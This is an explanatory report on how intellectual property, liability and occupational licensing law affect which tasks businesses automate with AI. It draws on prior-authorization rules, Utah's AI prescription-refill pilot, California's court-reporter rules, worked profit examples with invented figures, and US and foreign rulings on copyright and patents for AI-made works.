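# How Intellectual Property, Liability and Licensing Law Shape Which Work AI Automates

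## What the claim is and the legal terms it uses

Three bodies of law affect whether a business can profitably replace a worker with artificial intelligence (AI). Intellectual property law determines whether the business can stop competitors from copying what the AI produces. Liability law determines who pays when the output causes harm. Licensing law reserves certain work for people who have government permission to do it. Some policy writers and economists argue that these laws shape which work AI takes over, and that in some fields they matter more than the technology.

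Health insurance is a small-scale example of the idea. Before a US insurer pays for an expensive scan or operation, it often requires the doctor to request approval, a step called prior authorization. A reviewer compares the patient's records with the plan's medical criteria and approves or refuses the request. Software generally needs about the same ability to recognize a request that meets the criteria as one that fails them, but Washington State law treats approvals and refusals differently. Since June 11, 2026, only licensed physicians or other health professionals there may refuse a request as medically unnecessary, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, a summary of new rules in seven states. The restriction also covers delays and changes to care, but not approvals. Insurers describe a similar practice. Their trade association, AHIP, told regulators that AI would speed up approvals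 and that a clinician would review any denial on medical grounds, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025).

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that law delays or redirects automation. The insurers, for example, use software to automate approvals instead of denials. Other rules might steer AI toward tools that assist professionals or that let customers do the work themselves. This form of the claim is hard to deny, since almost any compliance duty delays something. The interesting questions are how long the delay lasts and how much it affects.

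The strong form of the claim is that in some fields law matters more than AI capability. It holds for a field at a given date if repealing the legal rule while the AI stayed the same would move more work to AI than improving the AI while the rule stayed in place. A field can fail this test one year and pass it a few years later, because once AI does a task well, further improvement changes little and any remaining rule becomes the obstacle.

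Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, comes close to the strong form of the claim. He considers Mark Zuckerberg's thought experiment in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and asks what good that would do when a human lawyer still has to file the motion. He concludes that how the legal system draws the line between people and machines "will determine how deeply AI transforms the economy." US courts let individuals file for themselves, which weakens the example, but the argument still applies to work that nobody may do without a license.

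*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) puts a similar view into numbers. It scores each task for technical capability and for risk, then computes an automation index between 0 and 1. The index is zero where failure could cause severe physical harm, however capable the AI is, and at most 0.3 where the legal, reputational or compliance risk is significant. These cut-offs, which the paper describes as heuristic, are assumptions built into the model, so its low scores for risky work are not evidence that risk or law holds automation back.

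### Tasks, jobs and two uses of AI

To estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could technically do or speed up, researchers usually score its tasks one by one and average the scores. The task lists often come from O*NET, a database that covers around 800 US occupations. The average is a measure of the occupation's exposure, and a high score does not mean that anyone will lose a job.

In this report, automation means that AI does a task that a person was paid to do, and no person does or redoes it. Augmentation means that a person still does the task but uses AI to do it faster or better. The AI company Anthropic uses this distinction in its exposure measure, which gives full weight to automated uses of its model Claude and half weight to augmentative ones. When rules require a person to check the AI's work, the task can be hard to classify as either. A physician who works through every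 chart again is redoing the task, while one who signs whatever the software proposes adds little more than a signature.

### The legal terms

An output is protectable if the law lets someone stop others from copying it. Copyright arises automatically and protects original expression, such as an article, a song or a piece of code, but not the underlying idea. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the application, even if they later invent the same thing independently. In return, the inventor must show that the invention is new and not obvious, and must publish how it works. A trade secret is valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep to itself, such as a recipe or a customer list. The law forbids stealing it, but a competitor who works it out honestly may use it. These differences matter for automation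 because US copyright covers only expression created by a human, whereas a trade secret needs no human author. A publisher that replaces its illustrators with AI may therefore be unable to stop others from copying the new pictures.

Liability law distinguishes negligence from strict product liability. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is hurt. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that someone, perhaps the clinic that used the system or the company that built it, failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts judge it against what a competent colleague would have done. Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. The difference is smaller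 in practice because many US courts judge a product's design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Courts have also traditionally applied strict liability to goods but not services, so whether it covers an AI system depends largely on which of the two the system is.

Companies try to shift these costs by contract. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot program, stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, on the ground that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

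An occupational license is a government permission that a person needs to do certain work for pay. It is issued to an individual, who usually has to pass an exam. Certification protects only a job title. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, report that the licensed share of the US workforce grew from about 5% in the 1950s to roughly 25% by the early 2000s. Rinehart puts the present figure at around a fifth of jobs. A machine cannot qualify for a license, and several other kinds of rule also require a human.

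### Other reasons why people keep the work

When a task stays with people, the reason may be the law, or it may be that the AI still makes too many mistakes. According to *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (Pohle, 2026), the national association of court reporters, who produce the official word-for-word record of a hearing, says AI-assisted transcription remains prone to errors. The association points to a 2023 murder trial in which a backup digital system produced a transcript that the defense called too flawed to be of much use. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) offers some independent evidence that software is less accurate than people. Its software transcripts differed from human ones by 5.14% of words, while two human transcribers differed from each other by 2.57%. Texas requires court reporters to reach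 95% accuracy at 225 words a minute, which the software would have narrowly missed, though radio speech and a live dictation test are not really comparable.

Error rates alone do not predict where AI takes over, however. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gathers estimates by occupation. It assumes a failure rate of 30% for AI in software development, based on studies of security flaws in AI-written code, and 25% for legal research, where two specialized tools invented or misstated material in 17% and 33% of answers. These figures describe older tools. But if error rates alone decided which jobs AI replaced, programmers should have been at least as safe as legal researchers, and the same paper cites a fall of roughly 20% in employment among young software developers. Part of the difference may be that errors in code are easier to find, because a developer can run a program to see whether it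 works and there is no equivalent test for a legal brief.

The task may also be a small part of the job. The economist Luis Garicano, whose views the investment firm William Blair reports, says "the task is not the job" and gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans is one of several duties. He adds that demand for a service often rises as its cost falls, so cheaper scans could mean more scans and more work for radiologists. Both arguments explain how a job can survive after AI takes over one of its tasks, but not why a person still does a task that AI can do. Besides law, the plausible explanations for that are unreliable AI and slow reorganization.

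Reorganization is slow because a firm has to connect its data, change its software and reassign its people before AI can do much. Anthropic's figures suggest how large this effect can be. By the exposure ratings it uses, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, yet Claude covered only 33% of them. Few of those occupations require a license, so law is an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. (The measure sees only Claude, and misses work that people do with other companies' models.)

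### Why the explanations are hard to pull apart

Legislatures tend to regulate the tasks where mistakes do the most damage and are hardest for an outsider to spot. Firms would be cautious about those tasks even without a law. In its objection to the Utah pilot, for example, the Utah Medical Board (2026) wrote that overseeing refills is reserved for licensed practitioners "for critical safety and clinical reasons." If the board is right, the license requirement reflects a real danger, which would remain an obstacle if the requirement were removed.

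Measurements of the barriers show the same clustering. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates how readily people could delegate tasks to AI agents and flags the barriers. Among professionals, accountability barriers such as signatures and liability affect 44.8% of the work, weighted by task. Trust barriers affect 50.2%, and 64.2% depends on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. One task can have all three flags, so the index does not identify a single cause. For clerical work, the accountability figure is only 10.8%, but the trust figure is also low, at 18.0%.

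Other studies combine legal barriers with other kinds when they define their categories. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) separates gaps in capability from other barriers, but puts "regulation and cost of error" under one heading. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scores each task twice, for what AI could complete with no barriers and for what is realistic for a typical employer. It lowers the second score for licensing and liability rules and also for poor computer systems, so the effect of the law cannot be isolated from the difference between the two scores. Anthropic lists representing clients in court with pruning trees, a physical task, as "beyond AI's reach", although court representation also requires a license, which a better model would still lack.

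Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*. Software that gathers and sorts documents was often used in journalism, law and the public sector, but not necessarily in medicine. Lawyers declined to use AI to tailor messages to their audience, while people in the other fields did use it for this. Legal exposure influenced whether people used AI, as did professional habit, doubts about the tools and concern for the people affected. Only two of the 16 were from the legal field, so the study can suggest causes but cannot rank them.

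Even the prior authorization example doesn't clearly show the effect of law. A wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, so a careful insurer might keep clinicians reviewing refusals even without a statute. AHIP's promise also covered states without an AI law. But the National Health Law Program, a patients' rights group, said the industry's commitments "largely repeat existing obligations". If so, older law already required most of what the industry promised.

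### Evidence that could separate them

The most useful evidence comes from situations where the task is the same but the rule differs. California's courts come close to this. State law lets a court electronically record a misdemeanor or a small civil case when no court reporter is available, but forbids it in most other civil cases, including child custody, even though the equipment is the same. In Los Angeles, all or nearly all courtrooms already had that equipment. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, Guerrero (2026) wrote for the state's Supreme Court that, as a technical matter, an accurate record does not require a court reporter, and noted that federal courts and many states commonly rely on recordings.

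The ban left the work undone more than it kept people doing it. Between April 2023 and March 2026, about 3.0 million of 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings had no word-for-word record, according to California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*. Unreliable technology doesn't explain this well, because even a flawed recording preserves more than no recording. However, the case concerns audio recording, and a person may still operate the machine and type up the result, so it is more direct evidence about the effect of a legal ban than about AI.

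A change in the rule allows a second kind of comparison, before and after the change. On August 10, 2026, the same court held that judges must provide some way to make a record, by machine if necessary, for litigants who ask for one and cannot afford a private reporter. The ban still applies to everyone else, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) explains. If law was the main obstacle, recordings should now become more common among poorer litigants and stay rare among those who can pay. Comparing the two groups over the same months would also control for improvements in the technology, which reach both.

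Some rule changes are less informative. North Dakota stopped using stenographers in 2026 and now records all proceedings, but Pohle reports that the reasons included a shortage of court reporters and the high price of transcripts. Places often loosen a rule because the old arrangement was already failing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with changes that the shortage was causing anyway.

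Utah's prescription pilot is a before-and-after case that involves AI itself. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal regulator signaled that it would not intervene. Anthropic had never seen Claude authorize a refill, although the ratings it uses class the task as fully exposed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with the company. Under the waiver, a physician must approve every renewal in the first phase. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says physicians will review renewals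 after the prescription goes out only if the first phase proves consistently safe. Because the state has tied the rule to the system's reliability, a later rise in automated refills will not by itself show whether the rule or the system's reliability had been limiting automation.

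## How legal costs change the decision to replace a worker

A law and an unreliable AI can each make automation unprofitable, and a simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a business sells a task one unit at a time, such as reading one scan or writing one script, and can give the work to a person or to AI. Its profit on each unit is:

Profit = V − C − (p × L × s × m) − H

The business calculates this figure once for the person and once for the AI, and picks the option with the higher figure. V is the revenue the seller can keep. C is the cost of production, either wages or computing. H is the cost of any human review the law requires.

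The terms in brackets give the cost of liability. Here, p is the chance that a unit of work leads to a claim, L is the loss from a claim, including legal fees, and s is the share of that loss borne by the deployer, the business using the AI. The insurance loading, m, is the premium divided by the payout the insurer expects. A loading of 1.25 means the insurer charges $1.25 for every dollar it expects to pay out.

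The chance of a claim is usually lower than the chance of a mistake. *The Institutional Window* lists several factors that affect whether a mistake leads to a payment and who pays. The claim has to be worth the cost of bringing, and the customer has to prove fault. The law may override a contract's cap on damages, or the state may pay instead of the provider, as it does in German child protection. Contracts mostly change s, the deployer's share of the loss. They can divide a loss between deployer and developer, but they don't assign any of it to the person harmed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. That paper also applies a standard idea from the economics of accidents, that whoever bears a loss has the incentive to prevent it. A deployer with a small s therefore finds AI cheaper and has less reason to check its work.

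### Reading a scan

All the numbers in this example and the next are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real fees, wages or premiums.

A clinic earns $40 for reading a scan, and the doctor's time costs $30. One scan in 10,000 leads to a claim, the average claim costs $32,000, and the clinic bears all of it, so the expected loss is $3.20 a scan. Insurers charge 1.25 times the expected loss to cover the doctor, or $4 a scan. The AI costs $1 a scan to run and causes no more claims than the doctor, but insurers have little experience of it, so they charge 1.875 times the expected loss, or $6 a scan.

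The result could change if the law required a doctor to review every AI reading. A review that takes 60% of the usual time would cost $18, and the doctor would carry the liability at the usual cost of $4. The result could also change if health insurers refused to pay for readings that no doctor had reviewed.

| Who reads the scan | Revenue | Production | Liability | Required review | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
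| Doctor | $40 | $30 | $4 | none | $6 |
| AI alone | $40 | $1 | $6 | none | $33 |
| AI, then a doctor's review | $40 | $1 | $4 | $18 | $17 |
| AI alone, insurers refuse to pay | $0 | $1 | $6 | none | −$7 |

Liability for AI alone would have to rise a lot, from $6 to more than $33, before the clinic preferred an unaided doctor. At the same loading, that means a claim rate more than five and a half times as high. Insurers could still affect the choice by paying a reduced fee for AI-only readings instead of refusing to pay at all. The clinic would then prefer AI alone to an unaided doctor at any fee above $13, but it would prefer AI with review to AI alone until the fee passed $24.

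The doctor's $4 liability in the third row is more doubtful. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine's recommendation looks like the legally safer choice, which could lower the figure for doctors who agree with the AI. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that whoever approves the last step is exposed even when the error came from a part of the system someone else designed. If the clinic had to insure both the doctor and the AI, it would still earn $11. The clinic would do better without the AI only if the doctor's liability passed $15.

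The weakest assumption is that saved time is saved money. If the clinic pays its doctor a fixed salary and has no other work for the doctor, it still spends the full $30. The clinic then earns $5 using AI with review and $3 using AI alone, both less than the $6 it earns using the doctor. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) allows for this in a worked business case. It starts with €1.69 million a year in avoided labor costs and subtracts a fifth for supervision and a smaller sum for errors, which leaves €1.25 million. It then multiplies that by the share the company can turn into cash within the year.

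A backlog of scans has the opposite effect. A doctor can review five AI readings in the time three ordinary readings take, and the clinic earns $85 instead of $18. The clinic then has good reason to use the AI but no reason to employ fewer doctors, so profit per task alone does not predict employment.

### A model with costs but no revenue

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a similar rule from costs alone. Moving a task from a person to AI lowers an organization's costs if and only if

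C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C is the direct cost of the person, R is the risk the person brings (errors, absence, resignation), and the primes mark the same quantities for the AI. The AI's risk combines unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. λ measures how heavily the organization weighs risk. The AI's direct cost includes a share of the cost of training it, which shrinks as more users deploy the system.

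This rule gives the same answer as the profit calculation when the customer pays the same whoever does the work, because revenue then cancels out. Banerjee and colleagues explicitly assume that the benefit of a completed task does not depend on who completed it, so the cheapest option is also the best. This assumption holds for the first three rows of the scan example, where a different fee would change the profits but not their order. It fails in the fourth row, where the insurers pay nothing for AI-only work.

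Their model also takes its risk figures as given rather than deriving them from liability, insurance or regulation. It applies the same λ to people and AI, although an insurance loading can differ between the two. In the scan example, that difference is the only reason the AI costs more to insure than an equally careful doctor.

Because costs in the model rise in proportion to the work, the cheapest option gets the whole task. A small improvement in the AI therefore changes nothing until the AI becomes cheaper than the worker, and then all the work moves at once. Banerjee and colleagues add that the model does not determine whether real firms would change so abruptly, because that depends on switching costs and on when AI becomes cheaper for different tasks and firms. They prove their results for an organization that minimizes cost and do not test them on data from real organizations.

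Both calculations treat the business as a single decision-maker, but Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues separate an organization's choice to buy an AI tool from a professional's choice to use it. A doctor or lawyer who could be sued personally may not use the tool even when the employer would profit from it.

### Writing a script

For some work, revenue depends heavily on whether the seller can stop others from copying it. Suppose a human-written script costs a studio 100 and an equally good AI-written one costs 5. A script brings in 180 if the studio owns it and 60 if anybody may copy it. If the law protects only the human-written script, the studio makes a profit of 80 from that script and 55 from the AI-written one, so it does better with the human writer. Under the cost rule alone, it would have chosen the AI. Actual copyright rules, which the next section covers, are less clear-cut.

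Copying matters less for an advertisement, because a competitor gains little by running another company's ad. If the writing costs are the same as in the previous example and the ad is worth 120 to the client whether or not others may copy it, the AI version earns a profit of 115 and the human version 20.

The human script is more profitable because ownership adds 120 to revenue, while AI saves only 95 in cost. The AI script would be more profitable if an unprotected script earned more than 85, a protected one earned less than 155, or the writer cost more than 125. Cheaper AI would not be enough, since even a free AI script would earn only 60. Having a writer use AI for the drafts may be better than either option. If this cut the total cost to 40 and the studio could still own the script, the profit would be 140. Ownership rules can therefore push a business to augment a worker's job with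 AI rather than automate it.

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) includes ownership in its model. Creators who work by hand collect a share β of the value of good work, while those who use AI collect only φβ, where φ is the protection AI output receives relative to human work. φ stays above zero because a creator can earn something without copyright, for instance by selling directly to a publisher. In the script example, φ is one third, and AI would become the better choice once φ exceeded about 0.47.

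In this model, the most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled produce nothing. Weaker protection for AI output lowers the skill level at which working by hand starts to pay better than using AI, so more creators avoid AI.

The human writer's advantage depends on people being able to tell AI work from human work. Yang and Zhang assume they can, citing labeling laws and penalties for misrepresentation. If nobody could tell, a studio could pass off the AI script as human and earn 175, and that advantage would disappear.

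The script example also assumes that losing ownership costs two thirds of the revenue, which may be too much. Yang and Zhang cite research by Li, Cheah and Kim, who found that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US court ruled that such art could not have copyright. A 32% loss would leave the AI script with revenue of about 122 and a profit of 117, well above the human script's profit of 80. The human script earns more only if the loss is greater than about 53%. The comparison is loose, because the price of a commissioned picture is different from years of income from a script, but it suggests that ownership protects human work only where most of the money comes from controlling copies.

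Competition can also reduce the value of ownership. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online image marketplace. After the marketplace allowed AI images, the total number of images for sale rose steeply, the number of human-made images fell sharply, and buyers preferred the AI images. Copyright owners can stop others from copying a particular picture but not from selling many different pictures that serve the same purpose. If a similar increase in the supply of scripts cut both revenues in the example by more than about a fifth, the AI version would become the more profitable one.

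### Costs and bars

Liability is a cost that falls as AI improves. If the AI reading scans caused half as many claims, its $6 claims cost would fall to $3, and a longer safety record might reduce the loading too. A rule that only a licensed person may do the work is a bar that stays the same however good the AI becomes, as is an insurer's refusal to pay for work done by AI alone. In the fourth row of the scan example, using an AI that cost nothing and never made a mistake would raise the clinic's profit from −$7 to zero, but the clinic would still use the doctor because it would earn $6 that way.

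The scan example also shows when the strong form of the claim holds, that law matters more than capability. While insurers refuse to pay, the clinic won't switch to the AI even if it is perfect. If they began paying the full fee, the AI would earn $33 without any technical improvement, and the clinic would switch. Where liability is the only legal obstacle, better AI can be enough to make the clinic switch without any change in the law.

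Forecasters often reason from falling AI costs, which works better where the law adds costs than where it bars AI from the work. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a task stays with AI once AI is strictly the cheapest option, provided that AI's costs never rise and human costs stay fixed. The proof also assumes low switching costs and no outside constraints. A license or payment rule is such a constraint, so a forecast for barred work also has to predict when lawmakers or insurers will change the rule. Better AI may persuade them to change it, but they may also act early, late or not at all.

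The distinction between a bar and a cost is not always sharp. A rarely enforced ban is in effect a cost. A 1% chance of a $500 fine would take $5 off the profit from AI alone and leave $28. Liability can become a bar if customers insist on insurance and no insurer will sell it. Missing ownership is somewhere in between. In the script example, cheaper AI can't overcome it, but a script that earned more than 85 without protection would.

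### Why required review limits the saving

A review requirement allows AI to do the task, but the employer must still pay a person to check the work. The doctor working alone costs the clinic $34 a scan, including liability. AI alone costs $7, a saving of $27, while AI with the required review costs $23, a saving of $11. Even if the AI became free and flawless and claims disappeared, the review would still cost $18, so the saving could not exceed $16, less than half the original cost.

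Banerjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a rule that reserves a minimum share of a task for people. If AI is cheaper, the organization gives people only that minimum, so the rule limits how much of the task is automated. With a minimum of 60%, their formula gives a cost of $23.20 per scan, close to the $23 above. But they divide the task between a person and AI, whereas the reviewing doctor checks all of the AI's work.

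The strictness of the limit depends on what counts as a review. If the law requires a full second reading, the review costs $30 and the profit is $5, so the clinic drops the AI. If a signature is enough and takes 5% of the usual time, the review costs $1.50 and the profit is $33.50. That is slightly more than the clinic earns from AI alone, because insuring the doctor is cheaper and the saving exceeds the cost of the signature. The clinic would therefore choose this arrangement even if the law didn't require it. Two rules that both require "human review" can thus have opposite effects.

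Voluntary review, by contrast, shrinks as AI gets better. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes how a firm might have its system accept output above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. The firm sets the threshold by weighing the expected loss from unchecked output against the cost of review and of the errors reviewers miss. By the same logic, the clinic would pay for a review only when the AI's expected liability for a scan exceeded $22, which is $18 for the doctor's time plus the $4 of liability that remains after review. The average expected liability is $6, so doctors would review few scans, and fewer as the AI improved.

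A business should know that its error rate is low enough before it skips review, and finding out can be expensive. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. In the scan example, a claim against the AI costs $60,000, including the loading. A review that caught every costly mistake would pay for itself if more than three scans in 10,000 would otherwise lead to a claim. Showing that the rate is lower would take roughly 10,000 clean audits, or $180,000 at $18 each. A large AI developer could afford that more easily than a small clinic.

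Businesses may skip the checks anyway. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Deploying unchecked AI then becomes profitable for each firm, partly because others bear some of the harm. This corresponds to a small s in the profit calculation. A clinic that bears only half of each loss pays $3 for the AI's liability instead of $6, so it has even less reason to pay a doctor $18 to check the AI's work. Required review prevents firms from skipping the checks, but it also limits their savings.

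Reviewers also need to stay skilled enough to catch mistakes. *The Institutional Window* cites a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, although other researchers dispute that AI was the cause. The paper then uses a model, not observed data, to estimate what share of cases people must work through themselves, instead of just approving, to keep their skill. The share rises as AI improves, because people learn from its failures and these become rarer. It is 75% for software development, where the paper assumes that AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, where it assumes 10%. If the clinic's doctors read 92% of scans in full and AI read the rest alone, the clinic would earn about $8 a scan, only $2 more than without AI.

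## Who can own AI output, and what that does to media work

In the script example, the studio owned either the whole script or none of it. Real cases usually fall in between, because US copyright law protects the parts of a work that a person created but not the rest. How much a media company loses by using AI therefore depends on what the AI makes and how much a person adds or changes.

### Why a machine cannot be an author

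The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the case that settled the simplest question, whether a work can be copyrighted if its only author is an AI system. He applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author and saying that the machine had created it autonomously, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

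In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court inferred the meaning of "author" from the rest of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or children, and applicants must give the author's nationality or home country. The court reasoned that such provisions make sense only if the author is human. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, cites cases before *Thaler* in which judges took a similar view of a wildflower garden and a monkey that photographed itself.

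Copyright is automatic, but the owner of a US work normally has to apply for registration before suing over a copy. A registration certificate also leads courts to presume the copyright is valid. A company whose application is refused can still sell the work, but it will struggle to convince a buyer that nobody else may use it.

Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the court did not decide how much human direction is enough for copyright when a person uses AI as a tool. Most media companies need an answer to that question.

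### How much a person has to contribute

People who use AI commercially usually write a prompt, reject the poor results and try again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with current technology, this process does not make them authors.

The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a hired artist. Courts have held that a customer who tells programmers what the software should do, or gives a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan, supplies only ideas. But a man who assembled maps and told a printer exactly how to combine them could be an author, because the printer carried out his instructions mechanically. By this reasoning, a user owns what the AI produces only if the AI's part is equally mechanical.

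To show that prompts alone don't give users enough control to claim authorship, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the pipe but left out the detailed wood that the prompt asked for, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. The Office says that revising the prompt many times doesn't strengthen the user's claim, because each attempt gives another result left partly to chance and copyright doesn't reward effort alone.

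Critics reply that copyright has never required complete control. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should count as the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's own conception. Other commenters pointed to Jackson Pollock's splattered paint and to wildlife photographs from a stationary camera. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colors and layers and moved the paint himself, and that the photographer chose the angle and the exposure. That answer is convincing for a one-line prompt, but less so when someone uses hundreds of prompts to settle the pose, the lighting and the composition. One cat picture from an early-2025 system is not enough evidence to decide that case.

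The Office accepts that future tools might give users enough control to be authors, but adds that tools that automatically rewrite prompts could reduce users' control. Progress in AI could therefore loosen the human authorship requirement or leave it unchanged.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times, chose one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that the picture won a state art competition and that Allen's lawyers cited the win as evidence of its originality. Allen also argues that an AI system is a creative tool like a camera. The government replies that Allen "likely could have successfully registered the Work" by disclaiming the underlying Midjourney image, but that he refused.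 Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reports that both sides had filed their arguments by early 2026 and that the case was still pending on May 28.

A win for Allen might change less than it seems. The government says the court should ask only whether the Office acted reasonably on the record it had. IP & Media Law Updates explains that the court could simply tell the Office to examine the facts of each application more closely. The same is true of a suit that Ankit Sahni filed in California on May 8, 2026. Sahni had photographed a sunset and asked an AI program to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Sahni's case may be stronger than Allen's because the program started from Sahni's own photograph.

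### What the law protects in a mixed work

The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI. Its decisions and examples show fairly clearly what an owner gets.

| What the person did | What copyright covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote prompts | Nothing in the output | The cat with the newspaper |
| Drew a picture that remains visible in the AI version | The visible drawing, but not the realistic lighting and depth the AI added | *Rose Enigma*, an image of a masked face with roses |
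| Supplied a photograph for the AI to restyle | Nothing, in the Office's view, because the photograph was no longer clearly visible | Sahni's sunset |
| Wrote a text and arranged AI images around it | The text, and the selection and arrangement of text and images | *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book |
| Edited an AI image | The edits, if they are creative enough | Allen's Photoshop changes |
| Made a film with some AI effects | The film as a whole, but not the effects on their own | A generated background |

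A studio loses little by generating a film's backgrounds. A competitor could copy a background but not the scene in front of it, and few people would pay for the background alone. The studio could lose more by generating a character, because much of a character's value may come from sequels, games and toys. If a studio got its hero's appearance from a prompt, other companies could copy that appearance, though trademark law might stop them from using it to sell toys under the studio's name. The human authorship requirement should therefore protect the work of character designers and songwriters better than that of background artists.

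Even for protected roles, the law requires human expression but sets no minimum number of working hours. A studio could generate ten drafts, keep one writer to thoroughly rewrite the best one, and own everything that writer contributed. If five writers used to share the work, the rule gives the studio a reason to keep one of them but not the other four, who might lose the work.

### Other countries' rules

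South Korea takes nearly the same position as the United States. Under its official guidance, only the part of an AI output that a person changes can have copyright, although a creative arrangement of outputs can also be registered. Japan's guidance is more open to copyright in AI output. Officials there would weigh the amount and content of the prompts, the user's selection among the results, any later corrections and the number of attempts, so Allen's 624 attempts would at least be relevant.

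Chinese courts have gone further, though not consistently. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court accepted that copyright needs a human author, but it protected an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion because the user's choice of prompts and settings showed enough intellectual input. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the user had not shown an original contribution. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's rulings, so a company there cannot be sure in advance that it will own what it generates.

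The United Kingdom has, on paper, the most generous rule. Its copyright act of 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author. The owner is normally whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation, and protection lasts 50 years. Courts have rarely applied the rule, and it is unclear whether the user or the company that built the AI counts as making the arrangements. In December 2024, the government opened a consultation whose options included abolishing the rule.

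If these differences in ownership strongly affect automation, British media companies should hand more creative work to AI than American ones. A fair test would compare works that earn nearly all their money at home, such as local radio drama or regional advertising, because a studio that sells worldwide has to plan for the strictest large market. Each country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so a London studio that owns a generated script in Britain may be unable to stop someone from copying it in the United States.

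### Patents require a human inventor too

US patent law also requires a human, but that person must meet a different test. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled in another of Thaler's cases that an inventor must be a natural person. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. Under that guidance, a person must have conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and complete idea of it in their own mind. The guidance withdrew a 2024 version that had used a test for joint inventors to measure the person's contribution against the AI's.

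A chemist who uses AI to search for a drug can still be its inventor. But if a system designed a molecule and nobody had a definite idea of it before the system finished, a patent would be in doubt. Patent examiners normally accept the names on the application, but a competitor may later challenge them in court. A company needs at least one human inventor to get a patent, so the rule protects the role of the person who conceives the idea much more than the jobs of those who run the experiments.

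### What studios and buyers ask for

Netflix publishes rules for the companies that make its programs. Its guidance of August 2025 asks them to report any planned use of generative AI and sets conditions for uses that normally need no legal review:

- The output does not recreate recognizable features of material the production doesn't own.
- The tools do not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
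- The tools run in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and is not part of the final deliverables, the files that the producer hands over for release.
- AI does not replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

Final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data and other people's intellectual property all require written approval. The fourth condition therefore requires approval for AI material that viewers see, rather than banning it. In July 2025, Netflix said that its Argentine series *El Eternauta* included an AI-generated shot of a collapsing building, which the team had finished about ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects.

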